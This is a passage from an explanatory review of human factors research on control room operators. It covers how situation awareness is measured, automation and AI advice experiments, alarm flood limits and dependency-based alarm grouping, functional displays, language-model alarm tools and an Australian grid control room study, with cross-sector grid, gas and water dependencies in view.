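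This argument was about operators and their own plant. A grid operator has never run the water system, so they have no old skill to maintain and no memory of how the reservoir level normally changes on a weekday evening. Operators are always out of the loop on other sectors, with or without automation.

### Measuring what operators know

Nobody can observe awareness directly, so experimenters use several indirect measures.

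In the situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks participants what was happening. The experimenter then checks their answers against the simulator's true values. But the freeze interrupts the work, and the questions test memory. An operator may not remember a pressure reading but still know exactly where to find it. The questions also provide hints, since participants asked about a tank's level will probably watch that tank afterwards. The method works only in a simulator because a real grid can't be frozen.

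In the situation present assessment method (SPAM), researchers ask questions while the task continues instead of freezing it. Participants can look at their screens before they answer, but the questions add to their workload.

In the situation awareness rating technique (SART), participants rate the situation and themselves after the task, on scales such as complexity, spare mental capacity and the quality of the information they had. SART is quick and needs no special equipment, but participants don't know what they have missed. A grid operator who doesn't know that a substation feeds a pumping station could honestly report excellent awareness.

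Eye tracking records where people look and for how long without interrupting them, but it cannot show whether they understood what they saw. A long look at one gauge can mean either careful thought or confusion.

*A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) criticises both SAGAT and SART as static, subjective and dependent on the scenario. SART is much more subjective than SAGAT, whose answers an experimenter can check. The paper's alternative for nuclear control rooms uses 212 reports of events at Chinese plants between 2007 and 2021. It estimates how awareness changes over time, and part of it predicts operators' SART scores with an average error of 13.8%. Those scores are self-ratings, so even a perfect prediction would reproduce operators' mistakes about their own awareness.

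### What happens when the automation fails

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the takeover problem in 1995. Participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge, and had varying amounts of control over the task. After the expert system failed, slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness, and the loss of awareness depended strongly on how much control participants had kept. The researchers thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, because people think less about information when they only receive an answer than when they have to produce one. Expert systems were a leading form of AI at the time, so this was an early experiment on AI as well as on automation.

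*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports another experiment, in which thirty people worked on a simulated control task. The researchers varied whether the person, the computer or both monitored the displays, generated options, chose one and carried it out. Performance benefited most when the computer carried out the chosen action, but only while the automation worked. After a failure, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

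Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined the results of 18 experiments to see whether this was a general pattern. They ranked automated systems by degree of automation, which rises when the computer takes on later stages of the work or does more of the work within a stage. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

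More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also lowered situation awareness and worsened performance when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. The harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions.

That boundary matters for the design of cross-sector tools. A display that shows a grid operator how the reservoir will last 6 hours analyses information, while a program that selects a substation for the operator to disconnect chooses an action. If the result carries over to control rooms, the display should reduce the operator's awareness less than the program, even if both use the same data. Swissgrid's move from advice to fully automatic activation crossed the boundary completely, so it could also reduce operators' awareness.

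### Does the trade-off appear in realistic control rooms?

Some researchers doubt that the results carry over. David Kaber, for example, questioned how useful the theory of stages and levels was to designers. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others would address some of these concerns.

Jamieson and Skraaning raised a more basic objection in their own response to Kaber. They accepted that Onnasch's team had chosen its 18 studies by reasonable criteria. But they agreed with the sociologist Charles Perrow that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and argued that the behaviour of complex systems is essentially unpredictable. They therefore had reservations about using experimental data to predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system, and preferred to draw design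 principles from observing such systems.

In 2020 the two researchers reported that they had not found the trade-off in realistic process-control work. Christopher Wickens and several colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test. They objected to the type of automation, how the study assessed awareness and the lack of a measure of routine performance, and they suspected that the study was too small to detect the effect. They also noted that the operators' own ratings gave some support for the trade-off.

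Neither side has strong evidence about working control rooms. A realistic study that finds no effect may have missed a modest one, and laboratory tasks leave out the colleagues, procedures and years of training that might protect a professional crew. The objection about complexity is also a problem for both sides on dependencies between sectors, because if results from a simple task don't predict behaviour in one complicated plant, they are even less likely to predict it across a grid, a gas network and a water system that affect one another.

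*Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes some habits that laboratory participants may lack. In American grid control rooms, operators still take most control actions themselves and coordinate them by voice. Experienced operators match what they see to patterns from earlier events, then test the match in their heads and with contingency analysis. They constantly check readings against simple rules, for example that the power flowing into a node should equal the power flowing out. They are also sceptical of new technology and expect extreme consistency from it.

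Such habits could protect operators from accepting bad advice, but they protect less against surprises from other sectors, because operators can recognise only the kinds of event they have experienced or trained for. Anderson and his co-authors also report that operators, unlike power system engineers, regard customer load as a tool and will shed it whenever the high-voltage grid requires it. Operators who see load this way have little reason to ask what a particular load supplies.

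### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

A more recent experiment tested AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Two papers report it, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) and *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024). The participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering. There were 23 without AI advice and 25 with it, although Abbas and colleagues give the total as 47.

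Both groups had the same plant diagrams, alarm list and on-screen procedures. The AI group also had a suggestion box, which showed the likely fault, sometimes before any alarm, and a short list of steps. To produce this advice, a probabilistic model of the plant detected the fault and recommended a range for each setting, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A reinforcement-learning program then picked an exact value, such as 5.6. If that value fell outside the range, the participant saw only the range.

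Each participant worked through three faults, in scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In one, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed. In another, the tank's main nitrogen supply failed, and participants had to switch to a slow backup. The last fault affected cooling and could not be fixed from the control room, so participants had to keep the reactor from overheating while a field worker dealt with the cause. Mietkiewicz and colleagues give these average times, in seconds:

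| Fault | First action, no AI | First action, with AI | Corrective action, no AI | Corrective action, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Reactor cooling | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

The AI group was faster in all six comparisons, but only three of the differences were statistically significant: the first action for the pressure fault and both actions for the nitrogen fault. On the cooling fault, the hardest of the three, the AI group performed no better overall than the other group.

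The AI group's awareness scores on SPAM were significantly lower overall. They were lower for monitoring and intervention, but the difference in planning was too small to be sure of. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the ten SART scales. This is the pattern to expect if people lose track of a process without realising it, although the questions in the two methods also cover different things. Abbas and colleagues state in their abstract that awareness increased, but in their results and discussion they report that it was lower with AI.

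**Workload.** Both papers say that the AI reduced workload, but the questionnaires only weakly support this. Overall scores on a standard workload scale did not differ significantly between the groups, and among its six parts only frustration was clearly lower with AI. When many alarms were arriving, the AI group's reported workload rose and its accuracy fell. Checking advice takes effort. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study in which computer help made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

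Participants with AI advice worked faster, kept closer to the correct settings and had fewer alarms than those without it. But the consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups.

The AI group also opened fewer detailed diagrams of plant sections, and eye tracking showed that they looked at the suggestion box more than at the procedures. They may have needed the diagrams less. Still, an operator who rarely opens secondary screens will miss what is on them, and in a grid control room those screens are likely to hold information about a reservoir run by another organization.

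Within the AI group, people who acknowledged the advice more often, or found it easier to understand, tended to have higher SPAM scores. This correlation may arise because attentive people engaged with both the plant and the AI's advice. Participants who knew the industry better tended to prefer the written procedures, while those with the least experience favoured the AI's suggestions. If the same holds at work, the operators who depend most on the AI will be those least able to spot its mistakes.

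In the formaldehyde experiment, people acted faster but were less aware while the AI worked. The experiment did not test what harm the lower awareness does when the AI gives bad advice or stops. The plant's ordinary automation failed, and the AI helped people deal with the failure. The researchers treated the AI's recommended settings as optimal and checked that following them exactly would restore the plant. By contrast, Endsley and Kiris took away the adviser.

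Earlier trials of decision support could easily have missed the loss of awareness. Abbas and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which 32 graduate students identified abnormal conditions in a nuclear plant. A support system cut their errors and decision time by 25%, but Mietkiewicz and colleagues point out that the study did not assess situation awareness.

### Repeated exposure

Watching people use a new tool for less than an hour reveals little about how they will use it after a year. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 addressed changes in people's behaviour with repeated use. More than half of the trials were medical, and the paper focuses mainly on healthcare, but its reasoning applies to any job in which software advises and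 a person decides.

The paper separates four effects. To see how they differ, suppose researchers measure how often operators choose correctly on a given day, depending on whether they have advice that day and whether they had it before.

| Advice before today | Advice today | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 80% |
| Never | Yes | 90% |
| Always | Yes | 84% |
| Always | No | 70% |

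The immediate effect compares people who get advice for the first time with people who never have it:

90 − 80 = +10 points

The habituation effect compares people who have always had advice with people who get it for the first time:

84 − 90 = −6 points

Adding the two gives the global effect, the difference between always having advice and never having it:

84 − 80 = +4 points

The skilling effect compares people who have just lost their usual advice with people who never had any:

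70 − 80 = −10 points

A single-session trial measures roughly the immediate effect, so here it would show a gain of about 10 points when the lasting gain is 4. It would not measure the skilling effect, which matters most in degraded operation. If a power failure cuts the link to an AI tool in a remote data centre, operators lose its advice during the kind of event they wanted it for.

In practice, habituation can increase or decrease people's reliance on advice. Wang and Baiocchi model people who accept advice more and more uncritically, others who tire of alerts and start to ignore them, and others who gradually learn when the tool is right. In the last case, a short trial would make the tool look worse than it is. Wang and Baiocchi also cite evidence that an algorithm's early mistakes can make people distrust it later, so two crews might come to use the same tool quite differently.

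Rare errors add to the difficulty. If an adviser is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and a crew receives ten per shift, the crew will see a mistake about once in 100 shifts. A trial that covers three faults will probably contain no natural mistakes, and a crew will have seen hundreds of correct recommendations in a row before it sees a real one.

The paper's solution is to assign people at random to several schedules. Some always have the advice, some never do, some start at different times and some stop at different times. This method assumes that advice given to one person does not affect anyone else's decisions, but control room operators on the same shift talk to one another constantly. Researchers would therefore probably have to assign whole crews to each schedule, which requires many more people.

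By this standard, the formaldehyde experiment was very short. The comparison between the groups also could not measure a skilling effect, because it included no one who had got used to the AI and then lost it.

### Human oversight in official guidance

Officials often rely on human oversight to keep AI safe. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with eight other security agencies from seven countries, published voluntary guidance called *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of such equipment unless there is a human in the loop. They say this oversight helps catch the AI's errors, lets operators supply context and keeps people trained for emergencies.

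The same document warns that staff may come to rely too much on automation, which would reduce their awareness of the situation and weaken their manual skills. Both statements can be true, depending on what the human in the loop does. Working out an answer and comparing it with the AI's gives an operator practice, but reading a suggestion and pressing a button to acknowledge it gives very little. Bainbridge made the same objection to having people follow a computer's instructions. The lower SPAM scores in the formaldehyde experiment are a reason to doubt that an operator with a good adviser will always have the context that the agencies expect.

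Other parts of the guidance depend less on constant attention. CISA and its partners recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, and a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. They also want staff to practise checking the AI's output by other means, and they warn that problems with an AI in direct control may escalate before operators notice. These measures fit the experimental evidence better, because a threshold still works when operators' attention lapses, and conventional automation can take over even if they are out of practice. Returning to manual control is harder because it requires skills that reliance on AI may have weakened.

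The guidance also encourages companies to explore tools that explain an AI's decisions, but says it is an open question whether these are good enough for operational technology. In the formaldehyde experiment, participants' understanding of the AI correlated with their awareness, which is mildly encouraging. An experiment that gave explanations to only some participants would be better evidence.

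Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. The high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A program that only recommends cheaper ways to route power might not count as a safety component.

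The Act originally scheduled these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems on this list.

Article 14 makes it possible for operators to intervene, such as by pressing a stop button, but they must first notice a reason to do so. The experiments suggest that noticing is harder than intervening. None of those described here tested whether a warning about automation bias makes people notice more.

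Problems that cross sectors are even harder for operators to notice. Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which would surely include a town losing its water. But a grid operator who cannot see the reservoir level cannot oversee that risk. The oversight measures that CISA and its partners recommend also concern a company's own systems. A falling reservoir would not trigger a threshold on power line loading, and an extra voltage sensor would not detect it.

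### Awareness of a second sector

In the navigation task, the thirty-person experiment and the formaldehyde plant experiment, participants looked after a single system. None of the experiments measured whether participants knew how their actions affected other infrastructure, so the results support conclusions about other sectors only indirectly.

The indirect argument can go in either direction. If advice draws attention away from secondary displays, an AI adviser could make a grid operator even less likely to think of the water company. But if the operator knows nothing about the reservoir to begin with, an adviser that received the water company's data and mentioned the 6-hour deadline would increase the operator's awareness of it, even if it made the operator somewhat less attentive to the grid.

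A simulator experiment could test which effect is larger. Participants could face the same choice as the earlier controller, between the substation that feeds the compressor, cell site and pumps and the one that serves homes and offices. They would be split into four groups, with or without AI advice and with or without a display of the three deadlines. The experimenter would pause the simulation and ask what each substation supplies, how long the power plant's gas will last and whether the reservoir reading is current. The experimenter could then check the answers against the simulator instead of relying on self-ratings.

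Some runs should include failures. In one, the map would leave out the compressor, and the AI would confidently recommend the wrong substation. In another, crews who had used the AI for several weeks would lose it at hour 4, along with the cell site. A second team in another room could play the water company, to test whether anyone picks up the phone and how long it takes.

The experimenters would need to word and time the questions carefully, because participants who are asked about the reservoir will learn that it matters and watch it from then on. To avoid creating the awareness they are trying to measure, the experimenters could save such questions for the last pause or ask different participants at different times.

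## Experiments on alarms and displays

Operators who are busy with the grid will usually learn of trouble in another sector, such as water, from an alarm, if they learn of it at all. Most experiments on alarms have each used a single plant, but they give a fair idea of how many messages a person can handle and what helps when there are too many.

### From a measurement to an alarm

Suppose the water company wants a warning before the reservoir in the earlier example runs dry. A gauge reports the volume, and software sounds an alarm when it falls to a threshold. If a mobile generator takes 2 hours to reach the pumps and the town uses 1,000 cubic metres an hour, the alarm must sound while at least 2,000 cubic metres are left. A threshold of 3,000 cubic metres gives the crew an hour to spare.

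Ripples on the water could push the reading back and forth across the threshold, making the alarm start and stop repeatedly. Engineers prevent this with a delay and a deadband. The delay requires the volume to stay below 3,000 for perhaps 30 seconds before the alarm sounds, and the deadband keeps the alarm on until the volume rises above perhaps 3,100.

Engineers also give each alarm a priority in advance. According to VanCamp (2016) in *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, they usually base it on how bad the consequences would be if nobody acted and how much time the operator has to respond. When the alarm goes off, the control system typically makes a sound and flashes a line in a list until an operator acknowledges it.

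According to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, every alarm should be useful and have a defined response, with enough time to carry it out. This rule is sensible but causes problems across sectors. Grid operators can't refill a reservoir, so an engineer who applied the rule strictly would delete a reservoir's low-water alarm from their screen unless their procedures gave a response, such as reconnecting the substation. *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness* (2016) advises care in such cases, because an alarm that requires no physical action may still help operators make better decisions later in the event.

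### How many alarms are too many?

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published the best-known limits in 1999, in a guide called EEMUA 191. The guide's fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024), but the limits below come from earlier editions.

| Situation | Alarms in 10 minutes | EEMUA's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Under 1 | Very likely acceptable |
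| | 1 to 2 | Manageable |
| | 5 to 10 | Likely too demanding |
| | Over 10 | Very likely unacceptable |
| After a major upset | Under 10 | Should be manageable |
| | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| | Over 100 | Excessive, and operators will probably stop using the system |

The American standard ISA-18.2 has similar targets. The International Society of Automation published it in 2009 and revised it in *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation* combines the two documents' definitions of an alarm flood. A flood is a period with more alarms than the operator can manage, for example over ten in ten minutes, and it ends when the rate drops below five. Both documents recommend that about 80% of alarms have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

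These limits rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped to write them, as VanCamp acknowledges. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, traces much of EEMUA 191 to a 1997 research report for the British regulator. Later studies have tested the limit for upsets more directly. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, describe an analysis of video from simulator training, in which operators needed an average of about 49 seconds per alarm. If alarms should take up no more than 80% of an operator's time, the number that fits into ten minutes is

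600 × 0.8 / 49 ≈ 9.8

This agrees with EEMUA's figure of ten, but professionals may be able to handle more. *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, an article in Chemical Processing by two of the people involved, describes experiments at Louisiana State University suggesting this. Students on a pipeline simulator responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes, but slowed down at 20. Refinery operators and pipeline controllers then worked for an hour at each of several higher rates. They took 19 seconds per alarm at 15 alarms in ten minutes and almost 26 seconds at 30. Thirty alarms at 26 seconds each take 13 minutes, so a queue built up. The participants had no other work to do, so 30 is an upper limit rather than a target.

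The rates in industry are often much higher. Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 operator consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants. About a third met the limit for normal running, but only two came close to the limit for upsets, and those two may not have had a bad upset during the study. At 24 consoles, more than 100 alarms arrived in at least one ten-minute period. Alarm rates in electricity control rooms are similar. *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a presentation by Kroposki from a US national laboratory, mentions floods of 1,000 alarms an hour, or about 167 in ten minutes.

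Operators disagree about which alarms are useless, which makes it hard to decide which to remove. Atkinson had 13 qualified operators rate the same 28 alarms in a simulator, and six rate 23 alarms in another exercise. Agreement was 0.175 in the first exercise and 0.196 in the second, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. All 13 thought that one alarm required action, while ratings of another ranged from "action" to "nuisance". If colleagues in one plant can't agree, a water company and a grid company are unlikely to agree on which of the water company's alarms a grid operator needs.

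### Four kinds of support in the same plant

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested how much different kinds of support help operators. It used the simulated formaldehyde plant from the AI-advice experiment, with the same three faults, but added two groups without on-screen procedures. The 92 participants were mostly master's students, and the analysis covered 87 of them.

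The baseline group had paper procedures and an unfiltered alarm system. The second group had paper procedures and alarm rationalisation, which filtered out less critical alarms and ranked the others. The third group had rationalised alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both plus the AI adviser. Only the cooling fault caused an alarm flood. To succeed, participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

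Amazu and colleagues estimated the chance of success with two statistical models, a Bayesian network and a logistic regression:

| Fault and model | Baseline | Rationalised alarms | With on-screen procedures | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control, Bayesian network | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Nitrogen supply, Bayesian network | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Cooling (flood), Bayesian network | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
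| Cooling (flood), logistic regression | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

For the flood, the Bayesian network ranks rationalised alarms with paper procedures first, while the regression ranks AI advice first. But the regression uses a single coefficient for the group's number, from 1 to 4, so its estimates tend to rise or fall steadily across the groups. It can hardly represent a peak in the second group, which makes its ranking weak evidence for AI advice.

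During the flood, the group with rationalised alarms made significantly fewer errors than the baseline group (p = 0.034). Adding on-screen procedures or AI advice did not change the error rate significantly, so the declines from 0.52 to 0.36 and 0.31 may be due to chance. The plant generated about as many alarms in the baseline group as in the group with rationalised alarms, so the benefit of rationalisation probably came from how the system presented alarms.

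The team also tried to predict errors from data that a control system could log, such as the number of alarms and the number of diagrams participants opened. The Bayesian network classified 89.5% of cases correctly, compared with about 72% for always predicting success, and identified 78% of the failures. The number of alarms was the best predictor, but the researchers counted alarms over the whole scenario, and a plant that is getting out of control produces more of them. To show that the method gives early warning, they would have to use only the first few minutes of data.

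How quickly participants first acted did not predict whether they succeeded. Quicker first actions were among the AI's clearest benefits in the earlier comparison, so that benefit may not have led to more success.

### Grouping alarms by dependency

Engineers rationalise alarms in advance. During an event, software can also group alarms that have the same cause, using the links in a dependency map.

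In the earlier example, one substation feeds a gas compressor, a cell site and a water pumping station. Suppose a fault trips the substation's transformer. Within a minute, a shared display that collects alarms from all four companies receives the transformer alarm and 40 others: 16 from the rest of the substation, 12 from the pumping station, 7 from the compressor and 5 from the cell site, which is now on battery power. The software could handle these alarms as follows.

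1. It collects the alarms that arrive within a set time, such as a minute, and matches each one to an item on the map.
2. For each item, it checks whether the other failures would be enough to cause the alarm. Losing the transformer would stop the pumps, for example.
3. It treats any alarm that the other failures cannot explain as a root fault. Here, only the transformer alarm qualifies.
4. It displays one message for each root fault, such as "Transformer tripped, 40 related alarms", and operators can open the full list.

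A flood of 41 alarms, four times the limit, has become a single message. VanCamp describes one alarm per abnormal event as the optimum and gives an example from a single plant, where a pump that stops unexpectedly can trigger alarms for pump failure, low flow and low pressure. Grouping those alarms requires knowledge of only one pump, whereas grouping the 41 requires a correct map of the links between four companies, which also need access to one another's alarms.

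### How a wrong map hides a second fault

Suppose the pumping station has a standby generator that the mapmakers left out. The map then contains the rule

pumps ← transformer

When the transformer trips, the generator should start, but it fails. Because the transformer fault is enough to explain the stopped pumps, the software adds their alarms to the group, and nobody hears about the generator. The correct rule, in which the plus sign means "or", is

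pumps ← transformer + generator

With this rule, losing the transformer would not be enough to stop the pumps, so the software would display a second message.

An outdated link can do the same. Suppose the water company moved the pumping station to a different substation last year, but the map still shows the old connection. A control fault happens to stop the pumps in the same minute as the transformer trips. The software groups the alarms, and a crew repairs the transformer in 3 hours, then finds that the pumps are still off. If the control fault takes 4 hours to fix, the pumps restart at hour 7, an hour after the reservoir runs dry. A crew that started on the control fault at once would have finished at hour 4.

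If the map instead leaves out the link to the compressor, the software displays the compressor's alarms as a separate fault. Somebody may waste time looking for a gas problem, but nothing is hidden. The reverse is true for deadlines, where a missing requirement hides trouble and a missing backup causes false warnings. Mapmakers therefore can't rely on one kind of error always being safe, because an error that is safe for deadlines may be dangerous for alarm grouping.

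Even with a correct map, the software cannot tell a burnt-out pump from one without power if both send only "pump stopped". It should therefore never group an alarm, such as high motor temperature, under a root fault that could not have caused it. If a grouped item does not recover within a few minutes of power returning, it should get its own message. Buffer times can also help. The cell site's battery should last 4 hours, so if the site goes silent after one hour, something else is wrong.

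Operators should still be able to see the grouped alarms easily. *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness* warns that an alarm that seems redundant may prompt an experienced operator to check for other symptoms. None of the experiments described here tested how operators perform when the grouping software has a wrong map.

### Displays that show functions

Most control-room diagrams show equipment and how it connects. A functional display, which researchers often call an ecological display, shows what the equipment is meant to achieve and the physical relations behind it, such as the balance between the water entering and leaving a tank. It is designed to help operators notice when one of these relations no longer holds, even if nobody foresaw the fault and wrote a procedure for it.

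Catherine Burns and colleagues published an experiment on functional displays in 2008. The team included Jamieson and Skraaning, who doubt that simple laboratory tasks predict behaviour in complex systems. Six crews of licensed nuclear operators, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator, worked in a full-scale simulator of their own type of plant. They used functional displays for the turbine side in some scenarios and more conventional displays in others.

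Functional displays improved situation awareness in events that the plant's designers had not planned for, when the crews had no procedures. The benefit appeared mainly while the crews were detecting the problem. Functional displays had no such advantage when procedures were available. The researchers recommended combining them with displays designed around specific tasks.

Six crews are a small sample, but this is some of the best evidence here, because the participants were professionals and the plant was complex. Operators are also likely to lack a good procedure for a cascade across sectors. A functional display for the reservoir might show the pumps' power supply, the inflow, the outflow and the remaining volume together, so that a grid operator could see how opening a breaker affects the water balance. However, the crews knew the plant well, while most grid operators would be learning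 how a water system works from the display itself.

### Language models as alarm assistants

Some newer tools let operators ask questions about alarms in ordinary language. One is aLLarMa, which the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation, presented in its *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026). An operator can, for example, ask for all voltage alarms, or for alarms that keep switching on and off, and get a table, a network diagram and a written explanation. The tool can shorten its explanations for experts, and a recent update added basic suggested actions.

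EPRI promises faster decisions and quicker identification of critical alarms. It also says the tool's design eliminates hallucinations (statements the language model makes up) by keeping the operational data separate from the model. The presentation reports no measured effect on operators. Even if the model never makes anything up, its answers can only be as complete as the data. If the compressor is missing from the network data, an operator who asks what depends on the substation will get a fluent answer that matches the data but omits the compressor.

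The National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, is developing the SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool (SEA-IT). Kroposki's presentation shows a mock-up in which an operator asks the tool to check the alarms and run simulations. The tool reports that many lines are down and no measurements are arriving, and offers to restart the data link. It then reports overloaded lines and falling frequency, offers to recalculate the power flows and adjust generation, and points to the relevant emergency procedure.

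If no measurements are arriving, operators need to know what data the new calculation would use. The mock-up does not make this clear, and an operator in a hurry could easily answer "yes" to each prompt. Kroposki lists collaboration with gas, water and telecommunications as a function of future control rooms but, like EPRI, does not report a measured effect on operators.

Both tools could avoid one dependency on data centres. EPRI says that aLLarMa can run on a laptop or a local server without an internet connection. Kroposki's laboratory wants its grid language model to do the same, partly because he believes American reliability rules prohibit cloud services for this use. A local tool would keep working if the outside link failed, but without any readings that came over that link.

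The closest measured evidence comes from the formaldehyde plant, whose AI adviser did not use a language model. The adviser brought no clear benefit in the alarm flood, where EPRI and Kroposki expect their tools to be most useful. A language model might do better because it can answer follow-up questions, but operators would need time to type the questions and read the answers.

### Showing what the display cannot see

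In the reservoir example, the last reading before the cell site fails is 2,000 cubic metres. If the water company had set the alarm threshold at 1,900, the alarm would never sound. The operators could not tell from the silence whether the reservoir was full or the data had stopped arriving. Designers can show the difference in several ways.

The simplest way to reveal old readings is to display the age of each one. If a gauge reports every 10 seconds, the display could turn a value grey after 30 seconds and show when it arrived. The time stamp should come from the gauge or equipment near it. If a server in the control room stamps each value when forwarding it, an old reading sent again will look new.

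A quality flag is a label attached to a reading that marks it as measured, estimated, entered by hand or suspect. The flag must stay with the reading in every transfer between systems. If the water company's software passes on the number without the flag, the grid operator may mistake an estimate for a measurement.

A heartbeat is a message that equipment sends at regular intervals to show that it and the link are working. Some devices report only when a value changes, so without a heartbeat, a long silence could mean a steady value or a dead link. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a warning after three missed beats, operators would learn of the failure in about half a minute. The check should include the alarm software, which failed without the operators' knowledge in one control room before the North American blackout of 2003.

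Predictions need a range. Suppose the town uses between 1,000 and 1,500 cubic metres an hour after the data stops at hour 4. After another t hours, the volume is between

2,000 − 1,500t and 2,000 − 1,000t

At hour 5 the reservoir therefore holds between 500 and 1,000 cubic metres. A crew that sees the range can plan for the lower figure. But the range covers only uncertainty that the designer thought of, so it would not have revealed a missing compressor.

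There is little evidence that operators notice and use any of these marks. None of the experiments described here compared displays with and without them, and the "no measurement" message in SEA-IT's mock-up is only an illustration. Operators in field studies have asked for warnings about failed software modules, but preferences are a poor guide to performance. In the Louisiana experiments, 80% of the professionals preferred a display that grouped alarms by priority, although it helped them less than it helped the students.

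Those professionals also coped with high alarm rates by spending less time on low-priority alarms. A lost data link does no direct damage, so engineers may well give its alarm a low priority, and operators would then get to it last. Engineers may also remove the alarm when they clean up the system, since VanCamp lists hardware diagnostics among the common sources of nuisance alarms. Removing such alarms may be harmless in a refinery, but in this example it could remove the only sign that the reservoir reading has frozen.

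Marking every stale value can also cause a flood of warnings, because one failed cell site may freeze hundreds of readings. Software could combine them into one message, such as "Cell site lost, 200 readings frozen since 14:00". This would require a map of which readings pass through that site, and if the map wrongly included a gauge that had failed for another reason, the message would hide that fault.

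## Field studies and exercises with working operators

Most participants in the formaldehyde plant experiments were students. Working operators have years of practice, colleagues beside them and a telephone, so they may notice more than students do, but they may also be busier. Researchers have watched or questioned small groups of operators in Australia, the United States and Europe. Only the European project showed participants a display that covered several sectors.

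### Seven screens and 28 applications

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) balances supply and demand on the grid that serves the country's eastern and southern states. It has two electricity control rooms, one in New South Wales and one in Queensland, connected by a permanent video link. Each room has two operators on shift, each with seven screens. *Control Room of the Future* (Goodwin, Vered and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from Monash University studied the use of those screens.

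The researchers recorded an operator with about two years' experience and a specialist with five during a day of mandatory training in a room that mirrors the live control room. The pair worked through three scenarios of about an hour each: an ordinary day, a shortage of reserve generation, and sudden faults on the network. Both wore eye-tracking glasses, while cameras and six observers recorded what else they did. The team also spent a day in the live control room, where they could not record for confidentiality reasons, and held a workshop on future control rooms with ten AEMO staff.

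The training scenarios involved 28 applications, 10 to 12 of them in heavy use. The applications come from several companies and exchange little data, so the operators have to combine the information themselves. When a power line tripped, the specialist spent two and a half minutes investigating the alarm and switched windows 14 times, about once every 11 seconds. Another task, which combined an alarm with changes to the limits on power flows, took six and a half minutes and involved 12 switches.

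The windows also differed in their colours, so a colour that means danger in one may mean something else in another. In an audit of 49 interfaces, Goodwin and colleagues found at least 15 contrasting colours for highlighting data and five background colours.

During the line trip, the specialist kept one large alarm window open and heavily used a summary of the regional market. The less experienced operator had several small alarm windows open and barely looked at the summary. Because there were only two people and they had divided the work, nobody can tell whether experience, habit or role explains the difference.

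A dependency map in a separate program would have to compete with all of these. The specialist did keep returning throughout the first scenario to a diagram of the regional grid that stayed on one screen, in short glances that added up to about six minutes of the hour. AEMO's operators memorise this diagram in training. Adding dependencies to a diagram operators already know might therefore work better than giving them another window to open, although the researchers did not test this.

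The study also illustrates how hard it can be to look up what automation will do. A remedial action scheme is ordinary automation that detects a particular problem on the grid and responds, for example by shedding load or reducing generation. A scheme that sheds load could cut off a pumping station. AEMO staff told the researchers that the procedure for one remedial action scheme runs to about 170 pages.

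After each scenario, the participants rated their own awareness on SART. In the fault scenario, the operator rated the quality of the available information 6 out of 7, and the specialist rated it 4. The researchers did not compare either person's understanding with the state of the simulator, so the specialist may have been less well informed or more aware of what was missing.

### The telephone calls

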